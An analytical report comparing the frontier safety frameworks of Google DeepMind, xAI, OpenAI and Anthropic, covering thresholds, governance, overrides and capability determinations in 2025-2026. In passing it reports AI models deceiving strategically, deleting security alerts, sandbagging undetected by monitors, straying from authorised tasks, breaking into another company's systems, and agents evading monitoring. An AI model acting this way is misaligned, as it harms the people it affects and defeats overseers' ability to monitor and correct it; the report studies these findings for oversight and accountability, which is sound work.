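Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) made that kind of adjustment an explicit option. If the company judges that the risks remain acceptable and the model is still far from the CCL, the response plan "may include updating the alert threshold", where version 3.0 had suggested extra assessments. Version 3.0 also let the company adjust alerts, on the grounds that fast progress might make the buffer too small, but that would normally mean an earlier alert, whereas the new clause allows a later one.

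A company should be able to correct an alert that triggers much too early, since staff will learn to ignore it. But the people who decide that an alert was premature can now also change its threshold, and the framework does not list the thresholds, so an outsider would not see the change there. The alerts have also become less mechanical. Version 3.0 based them mainly on test scores, with an exception for AI research. In version 3.1, any alert may also draw on "expert assessments, and other sources of information", so both stages can involve judgment.

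Version 3.1 also added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), for harm that would be "significant" but not severe. There are two:

- A model reaches the CBRN level if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of attacks on that smaller scale.
- A model reaches the stealth and situational awareness level if it understands its surroundings and can evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, the company can't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control.

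A model at either level needs an assessment of the risk that remains after safeguards, but no safety case. This mostly tightens the rules, because Google DeepMind now has to act on dangers it could previously have left alone. The stealth level is nearly word for word the company's former first instrumental reasoning CCL. The new level has some criteria for accepting the risk, which the old CCL lacked because it was only exploratory, so the change is not really a demotion.

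Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) applied both tiers. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" in AI research, although some components of the work were becoming automated, with humans still involved. The lower of the two CCLs for AI research requires that a model has been used to speed up AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates". On its face, the finding puts Gemini 4 Argon below that level.

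A year earlier, Google DeepMind answered the same question more mechanically for Gemini 3 Pro. It gave the model 16 two-hour attempts at each of five tasks from RE-Bench, a public set of machine learning research problems. The combined score was substantially below the alert threshold, and Google DeepMind reasoned that a model so far from automating research could not be speeding it up much either. For Gemini 4 Argon, it added what it calls a holistic assessment of the risks from AI research.

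This move is reasonable because the CCL concerns what happens inside Google, which no benchmark measures directly. The framework had long allowed the company to use information about its own progress. But outsiders, who can rerun a public benchmark, cannot observe Google's rate of progress or say how many automated components would add up to a substantial acceleration.

Google DeepMind also uses judgment before any test, when it decides whether a later version of a model needs a full assessment. A new frontier model gets one before its first general release. A later version needs one only if it has meaningful new capabilities and the company believes these could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced another Gemini 4 model on November 10, weeks after the Argon report. Under the framework, Carbon counts as a version of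 the same model if it comes mainly from the same underlying training run as Argon. Google DeepMind would then decide whether the changes are large enough to need a new assessment.

### Who checks the reviewers

In version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind added a one-paragraph governance section. It describes the company's internal structure as "well-established and comprehensive" and says that responsibilities are clearly defined across the organisation, but it names no committee or officer. Elsewhere in the framework, "the appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, identifies the two people who make the decision.

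Outside testers' findings informed the decisions on Gemini 3 Pro. The testers used their own methods on an earlier version of the model, which the company considered similar to the final one. Google DeepMind's staff compared the findings with their own and found them mostly consistent. The most awkward result was a report that the model had a "substantial propensity for strategic deception" in certain limited circumstances. Internal experts accepted that this could affect users in rare cases, but judged severe harm very unlikely because the model was too poor at stealth. They may well have been right, but the company made the final judgment about what its outside testers' results meant.

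The report does not name those testers. A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the Gemini 3 documents complained that readers therefore cannot verify that the testers are reputable. The commenter argued that known testers could at least confirm Google's basic account on the day of release and say that they had seen nothing alarming, even if their full reports took longer. This improvement would take little effort and would not require Google DeepMind to give up any control over the decision.

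Google had faced a similar complaint before. Fortune reported in 2025 that AI governance experts had criticised the company for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without publishing its safety evaluations, apparently breaking promises made to the US government and at international summits. Google called the suggestion that it had broken its commitments "inaccurate". It later published a six-page model card, but Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance, called the card's safety information "meager". That July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) rated Google DeepMind's reporting on biological and chemical tests for the same model as moderately detailed, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4 as highly detailed. The Gemini 3 Pro report is much fuller than that model card, and outsiders could not have made the criticisms above without it.

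### xAI's numbers

xAI took nearly the opposite approach in the Risk Management Framework it published in August 2025, which set two numerical conditions for releasing a model. The first was that the model should answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, meaning requests for dangerous help that it is supposed to refuse. The second concerned loss of control. On MASK, a public test of whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure to lie, its rate of dishonesty had to be below 1 in 2.

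Rules like these leave nothing to interpret once the results are in. A model that answers 6% of restricted queries fails, and if the company released it anyway, anyone who could see the score would recognise a downward override. An outsider could not tell whether any decision about a CCL was an override. The rule also protects staff who want to delay a launch, because they can point to the number without having to win an argument about what it means.

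Developers still have to use judgment, but at an earlier stage, and much of it goes into choosing the test questions. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a model answers 1% of blunt requests for dangerous help and 12% of cleverly disguised ones. It isn't obvious what mix of the two a test should use. If the test has equal numbers of each, the model answers 6.5% and fails. If three-quarters of the questions are blunt, it answers 3.75% and passes.

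The size of the test matters as well. A model that would answer 6% of all such requests has about a 28% chance of passing a 100-request test by answering four or fewer. A company that tested several versions of the model and released whichever one passed would raise that chance without breaking the rule.

It is also unclear why the limit should be 1 in 20. An attacker can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of working, 20 attempts would give a 64% chance of at least one answer. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one wording will often refuse a similar one, but an average across many questions is still a poor measure of how often a persistent attacker would succeed. Google DeepMind's cyber test comes closer to measuring this because it counts one success in up to 200 attempts. The limit for MASK is even looser, since a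 model could lie in 49% of cases and pass.

Both of xAI's conditions measure how a model behaves, not what it can do. A weak model that answers everything would fail the first condition, while a model that could design a pathogen but reliably refuses would pass. Measuring behavior makes sense when people can reach the model only through xAI's own service, but it is less reassuring if someone steals the weights or gets around the refusals. That is why the other developers test capability separately, and xAI now does too. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports an assessment under the Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework. It covers malicious use and loss of control, and adds an assessment of dangerous capabilities in CBRN, cybersecurity and harmful manipulation.

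Keeping the same test from one model to the next limits some of this freedom. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) reuses the refusal test introduced with Grok 4, which covers requests about weapons, hacking, attacks on infrastructure and other serious crimes. This makes the scores comparable and prevents the company from picking an easier test for each launch. But developers get to know a test they use repeatedly, and they can raise the score by training a model to refuse those particular questions without making it much safer against new ones.

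A fixed number can also hinder caution. If a model answers 3% of restricted queries but a tester finds one prompt that reliably gets it to answer the rest, the model has still met the condition. Google DeepMind's reviewers could consider that discovery, because their procedure lets them use any evidence. They could make their decisions easier to check by publishing in advance how many of the 13 realistic attacks a model would have to complete to count as reaching the cyber CCL. They could still depart from that number, but they would have to explain why.

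## OpenAI's advisory group and its precautionary classifications

OpenAI also sets numerical pass marks for many of its tests, but reaching them does not automatically mean a model has crossed a capability threshold. A committee of senior staff weighs the scores against other evidence and advises the chief executive. Since July 2025, OpenAI has used this process several times to put a model in a higher-risk class although it could not prove the model belonged there. In February 2026, critics accused OpenAI of avoiding a required safeguard by reinterpreting its own rule.

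### Who may decide what

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, sets two capability thresholds for each area of risk. A model at the High threshold makes an existing danger significantly worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. A model at the Critical threshold creates a new kind of danger. High models need safeguards before release, and Critical models need them during development as well.

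Technical staff begin with automated tests. Each has an "indicative threshold", a score the company has chosen in advance as a sign that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. Staff put the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed the capability threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", slower work such as laboratory studies or attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model. If a model is over the threshold, staff write another report on its safeguards, and the group judges whether those safeguards are good enough.

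The group can only make recommendations, which OpenAI Leadership (the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates) "can approve or reject". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair, and it can act without the group, which cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review Leadership's decisions, and the board can reverse them where necessary.

OpenAI writes that a determination reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including doubts about how sound a test was. That wording permits overrides in both directions. One option OpenAI lists for the group is to conclude that a model is below the threshold, provided its scores stayed under the indicative thresholds. OpenAI does not list clearing a model whose scores went over, but it introduces the options with "These can include", so it hasn't ruled that out.

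Outsiders would have trouble telling whether Leadership had ever rejected the group's advice, because OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for releasing a major model, but not the group's recommendation. Employees can ask for a summary of the recommendation, so they could discover a rejection.

### From a risk score to a judgment about safeguards

The people at the top of this process have changed little since OpenAI (2023) published a beta version of the framework in December 2023, but the rules they apply have changed more.

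| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A Preparedness team reports monthly to the group, Leadership and the board | Staff write a Capabilities Report on each covered model |
| Condition for release | The model's risk score with safeguards is "medium" or lower | The safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Condition for further development | The risk score with safeguards is "high" or lower | At Critical, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
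| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test a model if OpenAI thinks it warrants this and testing is available |
| Final decision | Leadership, which the board can reverse | Leadership, which the board can reverse |
| A rival's unsafe release | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards, on conditions |

In 2023 OpenAI planned to run the same tests on a model with and without its safeguards, and to release it only if the safeguarded version scored low enough. It later called this approach flawed. A model that refuses every test question will look harmless until somebody finds a way around the refusals. Checking each safeguard separately is a better method, but it is harder for an outsider to verify that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" risk than to verify a score.

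The board also lost some of its automatic access to information, which it needs to reverse bad decisions in time. Under the beta version, the group's chair sent each case to the board as well as to Leadership, and the board received documents without having to ask. Under the 2025 version, the board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports.

In the provision about competitors, OpenAI writes that it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require" if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement of the new version,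 gives the same conditions.

This provision would relax the response to a determination without changing the determination itself. The public notice makes it more open than most such clauses. But the comparison with the rival is a weak protection, because if the rival has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could remove most of its own and still be more protective. The condition about overall risk matters more, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it is met.

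In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written to meet new legal requirements. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. The companion repeats the phrase about holistic judgment and also describes precautionary classification. When OpenAI could not rule out that a model had reached a threshold, it treated the model as having reached it "even in the absence of direct evidence". OpenAI gives this as an example of past practice and does not promise to do it every time. Anthropic's 2025 policy, by contrast, required the higher standard after an inconclusive result.

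Material changes to the companion document go to the board's committee for oversight, and OpenAI must publish them with its reasons within 30 days. These rules create a stronger record than the 2025 framework requires for its own revisions, which go from the advisory group to Leadership as usual.

### ChatGPT agent and the biology tests

OpenAI made its first High classification in biology in July 2025, for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and operate a computer on a user's behalf. In the system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but was treating it as High as a precaution. The safeguards included training the model to refuse dangerous requests, monitoring conversations automatically, and acting against the accounts of people who tried to misuse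 it. OpenAI had announced in June that it was preparing for a model at this level, so, like Anthropic two months earlier, it had started building safeguards before the decision.

OpenAI has applied the same classification to its later leading models, and more than a year later it was still a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports four tests for the High threshold in biology. Because the model refuses some questions, OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer.

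| Test | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Faults in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Practical knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Faults in unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Whether Astra passes the multiple-choice test depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, and the scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. Counting refusals as correct tends to overstate a model's ability, but it doesn't seem to have caused a false alarm. Astra correctly answered 38 of the 44 questions it attempted (86%), and it would still have passed if it had done equally well on the other 16.

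OpenAI therefore counted three of the four tests as over their thresholds. It thought two of those three might be saturated and was considering retiring them. That leaves one test clearly over its threshold and one clearly under, which supports a precaution better than a finding that novices could build weapons with the model's help. OpenAI said further laboratory studies might change the classification. Until then, the company has little reason to revisit it, because the safeguards already exist and keeping them is a fairly small burden.

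For the Critical threshold in biology, OpenAI was replacing two of its three old tests with three new ones. It set preliminary pass marks with help from a survey of 14 outside experts and published them together with Astra's scores. A company that publishes marks and scores together could choose marks its model misses, but here the gaps were large enough that small changes to the marks would not have changed the results. For example, Astra scored at most 0.40 against a mark of 0.60 on predicting how mutations affect a human protein, and at most 0.45 against 0.75 on ranking how well bat coronaviruses enter cells.

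### The first High classification in cybersecurity

In November 2025, OpenAI judged that its coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was below its High threshold for cybersecurity, but expected a model to cross it soon. Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI* that by December the company was assuming in its planning that new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI first applied the High cybersecurity classification on February 5, 2026, to another coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex.

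OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests, one for each skill that the company had found in past cyberattacks causing severe harm:

- Professional capture-the-flag challenges, in the style of Google DeepMind's hidden-text tests, cover finding and exploiting weaknesses. GPT-5.3-Codex did about as well as its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex.
- CVE-Bench, a public set of real weaknesses in web applications, tests whether a model succeeds consistently. The new model scored 90% and its predecessor 87%.
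- Cyber Range tests whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. The new model completed 12 of 15 scenarios, while its predecessor had completed 8.

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass the thresholds on all three. OpenAI had kept GPT-5.2-Codex below High because it was not consistent enough, but the two models differed by only three percentage points on the consistency test. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so that gap is about three successes in 102 attempts. GPT-5.3-Codex improved more clearly on the simulated attacks. In one, it worked out that a server was running modified software, found a copy of the program, reverse-engineered it and used what it learned to break in. Earlier models had managed this only when testers gave them the memory addresses they needed.

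OpenAI considered passing all three tests necessary but not sufficient for High capability. The simulated networks had no active defenders and less clutter than real ones, and CVE-Bench covers only web applications. The security company Irregular also tested the model on longer attack scenarios, and the model solved none of them. OpenAI still treated the model as High because it could not rule out that capability.

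Google DeepMind had drawn the opposite conclusion from a similar mix of evidence on Gemini 3 Pro a few months earlier. It ruled out dangerous capability because the model failed on realistic attacks, while OpenAI thought such a failure left the question open. The models and tests differed, so the results are not directly comparable. Both models had cyber safeguards, so the two decisions differed less in practice than in their formal classifications.

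OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the classification less carefully in public than OpenAI did in its system card. Fortune (2026) quoted him calling GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high' for cybersecurity", but OpenAI wrote in the system card that it lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The safeguards left most of the model's abilities available because OpenAI reasoned that security researchers need many of the same techniques as attackers. OpenAI trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests, monitored conversations for signs of attacks, and tracked each account's risky behaviour. Any logged-in user could use the model's advanced cyber skills, but people who often did high-risk work had to verify their identity to keep that access.

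### The dispute over "in conjunction with"

Those safeguards were mostly against people misusing the model. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, complained that OpenAI had left out safeguards against the model itself acting deceptively or sabotaging its developers' work. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported the complaint and the company's reply. Under California's SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its published framework.

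The argument depends on one row of the framework's table. For a model with High cyber capability, the safeguards OpenAI requires include protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". OpenAI lists no further condition there. In the neighbouring column, which explains the risks, it warns that a model with High cyber skills "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could get past the company's monitoring and the sealed environments in which it runs models. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction.

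OpenAI replied that its wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models with both capabilities. It had included this explanation in the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. The company believed the model lacked long-range autonomy and was therefore exempt, based on substitute tests and the judgment of internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group.

This reading has some support, because OpenAI describes the safeguards as specific to each risk, and the only risk in that row that comes from the model's own behaviour depends on autonomy. In a separate table of capabilities that OpenAI is still studying, the framework's entry for long-range autonomy gives a "potential response" of requiring a "misalignment" safeguards report if a model has High or Critical capabilities in any of the areas the company tracks. That could mean a report for every such model,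 or only for those that also have long-range autonomy, so the entry does not settle the matter.

Even if the critics were right about the cyber row, OpenAI could have met the requirement without new protections. In an appendix, it accepts "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the arguments that a model is safe from misalignment. If OpenAI had made that argument in a report, with the test results behind it, the dispute would have been about the quality of the evidence instead of the meaning of a phrase. The reply that Nolan quotes mentions the company's full testing and governance process but no such report.

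The evidence on autonomy was mixed. OpenAI told Fortune that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, but it wrote in its system card that the cyber results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". During one simulated attack, GPT-5.3-Codex set off alarms, found a key in a log, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that the model was much better at sabotage than earlier models when told to attempt it, but rarely acted deceptively unprompted. Apollo's tests were short exercises in a sealed environment, so they don't establish autonomy over long periods.

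OpenAI also applied two standards of proof in the same decision. It treated the model as having High cyber capability because it could not rule that out, but as lacking long-range autonomy because its tests had not demonstrated it. If it had applied the first standard to autonomy too, its lack of a definitive test would have been a reason for the safeguards.

If the critics read the rule correctly, OpenAI's interpretation overrode one consequence of the High classification, though the classification itself stayed in place. Because OpenAI did not think it was making an exception, nobody had to approve one or explain why it was safe. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought the company should have admitted that it had not followed its plan or changed the plan before the release. The Midas Project likewise argued that OpenAI should have clarified the unclear rule beforehand. That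 would have been easy, and it would have shown that the company had settled on the rule's meaning before it needed a particular answer.

In July 2026, some experts again doubted whether OpenAI had properly put the misalignment safeguards for internal use in place (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's agents had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while taking a cybersecurity test. By September, OpenAI was justifying internal safeguards for its next model by citing both the model's cyber capabilities and its "ability to act autonomously", which matches the reading OpenAI had defended in February.

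### Astra and the Critical threshold

That next model was Astra. A model crosses the Critical threshold in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra crossed this threshold. It had reached that conclusion the night before, based on several days of tests and expert assessments.

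Under the framework, a Critical determination requires OpenAI to halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards. But OpenAI paused only the activities that did not yet meet its new requirements: stricter isolation, better protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of all Astra's tool use. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described this as slowing development until the safeguards were ready.

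OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 18, 2026) reports that the company had paused reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and had put its largest planned training run on hold. New monitors watched for dangerous behaviour, and staff had to pause the monitored activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. The monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

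The two-week pause was expensive and shows that OpenAI was willing to delay its own work. It is weaker evidence that the threshold caused the pause, because OpenAI later explained that it had begun the pause after the Hugging Face break-in. The company had also said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but eleven days after finding that Astra might have reached that level, it was still promising a revision.

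After further tests, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, that it now believed Astra met the Critical threshold. Its earlier classification had been a precaution. Astra scored 100% on a public test of whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given and instead used a different one it recalled from 2024. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 recent flaws. Astra did much better on it than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

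The strongest evidence came from experiments in which experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas or direction. According to OpenAI, Astra took 29 hours to break into a widely used browser and run commands on the computer running it. The experts then found that the browser version tested lacked some of the public release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack. It succeeded against the public release after another 12 hours. In a separate test, Astra took complete control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

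Irregular's results were less decisive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and a cloud database. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI counted the evidence as enough, though a company that wanted to avoid the classification could have argued that one browser and one operating system are not "many" systems.

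An earlier change to the threshold made that conclusion easier to reach. The corresponding 2023 test for Critical was whether a model could find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects", which Astra had plainly not shown. The 2025 wording requires this only for many hardened critical systems. OpenAI had lowered the threshold more than a year before Astra approached it, so changing a threshold does not always favour the developer.

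OpenAI announced in the same post that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber skills to a small group of testers and monitored other users' sessions for unauthorised actions by the model. It had restarted its large training run on August 28, and it released Astra on September 3, less than four weeks after saying it could not rule out Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation and Leadership made the final decision, as the framework requires.

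OpenAI had to judge the safeguards against a standard it was still working out. The framework it published in 2025 describes High safeguards in detail but leaves the Critical standard for later. In the September post, the company explained what a Critical model's protections had to achieve and concluded that Astra's met that standard. That conclusion may have been right, but outsiders had no time to question the standard before the company applied it.

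OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to do badly on purpose, it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI had no sign that Astra did this unprompted to escape a classification. Still, a low score from such a model is weaker grounds for ruling out a dangerous capability in future determinations, because OpenAI relies partly on those monitors to tell whether the model was trying.

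### A shelved model and three dismissals

Later that month OpenAI held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how it behaved. Reuters, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), reported on September 28 that the company had dropped the planned October release. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

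This is good evidence that an unfavourable internal result can stop a commercially important launch. The decision was expensive, and OpenAI made it only weeks after releasing a model it had called its most aligned to date. But we can't tell from this case what happens when the advisory group and the chief executive disagree, since the company's leaders must have accepted the result to act on it. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

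The escalation route also depends on staff feeling able to report problems. The framework lets any employee raise concerns about violations and provides for outside organisations to test models. On October 9, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports both sides of the dispute.

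OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers disputed this and accused the company of putting its interests ahead of safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

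METR had good reason to be talking to OpenAI's staff. Two weeks after the dismissals, it published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents. A METR researcher and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, ran the test and found several ways for an agent to avoid the monitors. They also found that OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. OpenAI had acknowledged in August that its earlier monitoring did not cover all training runs.

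The two accounts of the dismissals are partly compatible. Someone whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still share something the company has forbidden, and a company can enforce a real confidentiality rule more harshly against people whose disclosures embarrass it. To settle the matter, an outsider would need to know what the researchers told METR, what the rules allowed, and how OpenAI had treated similar breaches. Whatever the answer, an employee who wants to challenge a determination now has to consider whether giving an evaluator the evidence could get them fired.

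## Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026: a staff survey, then a forecast

METR, the evaluator in the dispute over OpenAI's dismissals, spent much of 2026 examining how Anthropic judged whether AI had begun to automate AI research. Anthropic worries that faster research could very quickly bring on every other threat in its policy. This threshold is unusually hard to test for because a company's research pace depends on its staff and computing power as well as its models. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in February, measures of its own progress in August, and a forecast in November.

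### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

At the start of 2026, a model crossed the threshold if it could fully automate entry-level AI research. Anthropic would then have had to explain in writing how a model with goals of its own might cause harm and what the company had done about it. On February 10, Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out now took assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, as it had promised when it launched the previous model. This was roughly the document required for a model over the threshold, so Anthropic took much of the precaution without determining that Opus 4.6 had crossed it.

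Opus 4.6 had saturated most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, and Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to rule out that the model had reached its AI research threshold. The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Anthropic sent direct messages to the other five and concluded that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had lowered their estimates on reflection. It then reported that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold.

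METR checked this account in March and April, using the survey questions and Anthropic's summaries of the follow-up conversations. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, one of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different". METR objected to Anthropic counting a missing answer as a negative one, and expected the company to correct the report. METR thought it more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after the follow-ups and one did not directly answer.

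METR rated both the miscount and the width of the lowest answer as significant issues. That answer covered everything from 0% to 50%, so the survey would have come out unanimously reassuring even if all 16 respondents had put the chance at 40%. Anthropic's 2025 policy, still in force on February 10, required the company to be confident that a model was far enough below the threshold, and an answer that wide can't provide that confidence. METR suggested adding an option such as "very unlikely", defined as less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

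The follow-up messages could also have biased the result toward lower risk. METR worried that people might feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey, though it had no reason to think the pressure was strong in this case. Even neutral questions would have had an effect, because Anthropic put them only to people whose answers implied more risk. If three of the other eleven had imagined a harder threshold than the real one, their mistakes would have stayed in the count while the opposite mistakes were corrected. The survey's framing also favored lower-risk answers, because the key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months".

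METR considered the small sample a minor problem. If one in ten of Anthropic's researchers thought the model would probably qualify, a random sample of 16 would miss all of them about 19% of the time. People may also misjudge how AI affects their work, which a bigger sample would not fix. METR doubted such judgements because of its randomised trials with software developers, and it was especially sceptical of respondents who had spent little time with the model.

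The survey also covered only part of the danger. Anthropic argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating research. METR replied that progress might still speed up enormously if AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while humans only chose the direction.

METR still agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, though it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. Anthropic had privately shared examples of the model's mistakes and an analysis of how staff used it, which helped, but METR also needed evidence from outside the company. METR's own tests indicated that the model could not do such research, and months of public use had produced no credible reports that it had substantially automated any dangerous field.

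So Anthropic's determination was probably right, but much of the evidence that convinced METR did not exist at the time. Releasing a model that might be dangerous and waiting for reports is also a poor way to test it.

Anthropic was filling a gap in its evidence, not making a downward override, because no informative test contradicted the rule-out. The five initial answers were the closest thing it had to an unfavourable result, and it reinterpreted them after the fact. The reinterpretation would have been easier to defend if the company had announced beforehand how many such answers would lead to a closer review, and had followed up with all 16 people.

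### What doubling the rate of progress means

Two weeks after clearing Opus 4.6, Anthropic adopted version 3.0 of its policy, which merged two thresholds for automated research. The new wording referred to AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean either that capabilities were improving twice as fast or that researchers were twice as productive. Anthropic specified the first meaning in version 3.1, in April. It announced this as a minor clarification but acknowledged in the policy's changelog "some substantive changes" to how it would apply the threshold.

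Under version 3.4, which took effect on July 8, there are two ways to meet the threshold:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five.
- Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at double the old rate. It must be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

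Progress has to be double the "old rate" in both senses of the term. One is the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models.

In Anthropic's example of the doubling, a developer in a normal year triples its computing power and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Two normal years bring an 81-fold gain (nine times nine), so the rate of progress has doubled when the developer achieves an 81-fold gain, rather than an 18-fold gain, in one year.

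Doubling researchers' productivity would fall far short of this. If computing power still only tripled, better algorithms would have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain, which is three years of algorithmic progress at the normal threefold a year. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so making them faster helps less than one might expect.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses a simple economic model in which researchers' work and computing power for experiments matter equally. Researchers must then work nine times as fast (three squared) for algorithms to improve three times as fast. Doubling researchers' productivity would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of about 1.4, which would make the year's total gain in Anthropic's example about 14-fold. Cotra thinks researchers may actually need to work closer to ten times as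 fast, because faster research also uses up the easy improvements sooner, but stresses that this is very uncertain.

Anthropic therefore specified the meaning that is much harder to satisfy. Under the other meaning, it might well have crossed the threshold already. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that code per engineer had increased eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, though the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Still, the original phrase about compressing two years into one fits the harder meaning better, so the April change looks like a real clarification.

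The July change dealt with a more unusual case, in which progress would have fallen to half its old pace without AI, perhaps because computing power was growing more slowly, but AI restored it to the old pace. AI would then have doubled the rate of progress relative to what it would have been without AI. Anthropic decided that this would not meet the threshold, because it is trying to detect self-reinforcing acceleration, and a steady trend may stay steady. That aim is reasonable, but a company in this position would depend on AI for half its progress. If computing power started growing quickly again, progress could accelerate with little warning.

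Version 3.4 took effect a week before the date by which METR later thought Anthropic might have crossed the threshold. The July change doesn't seem to have decided the outcome, since Anthropic's measured progress was speeding up, not holding steady. But the company was still adjusting the rule when it was very close to the threshold, which it conceded "has proven difficult to operationalize".

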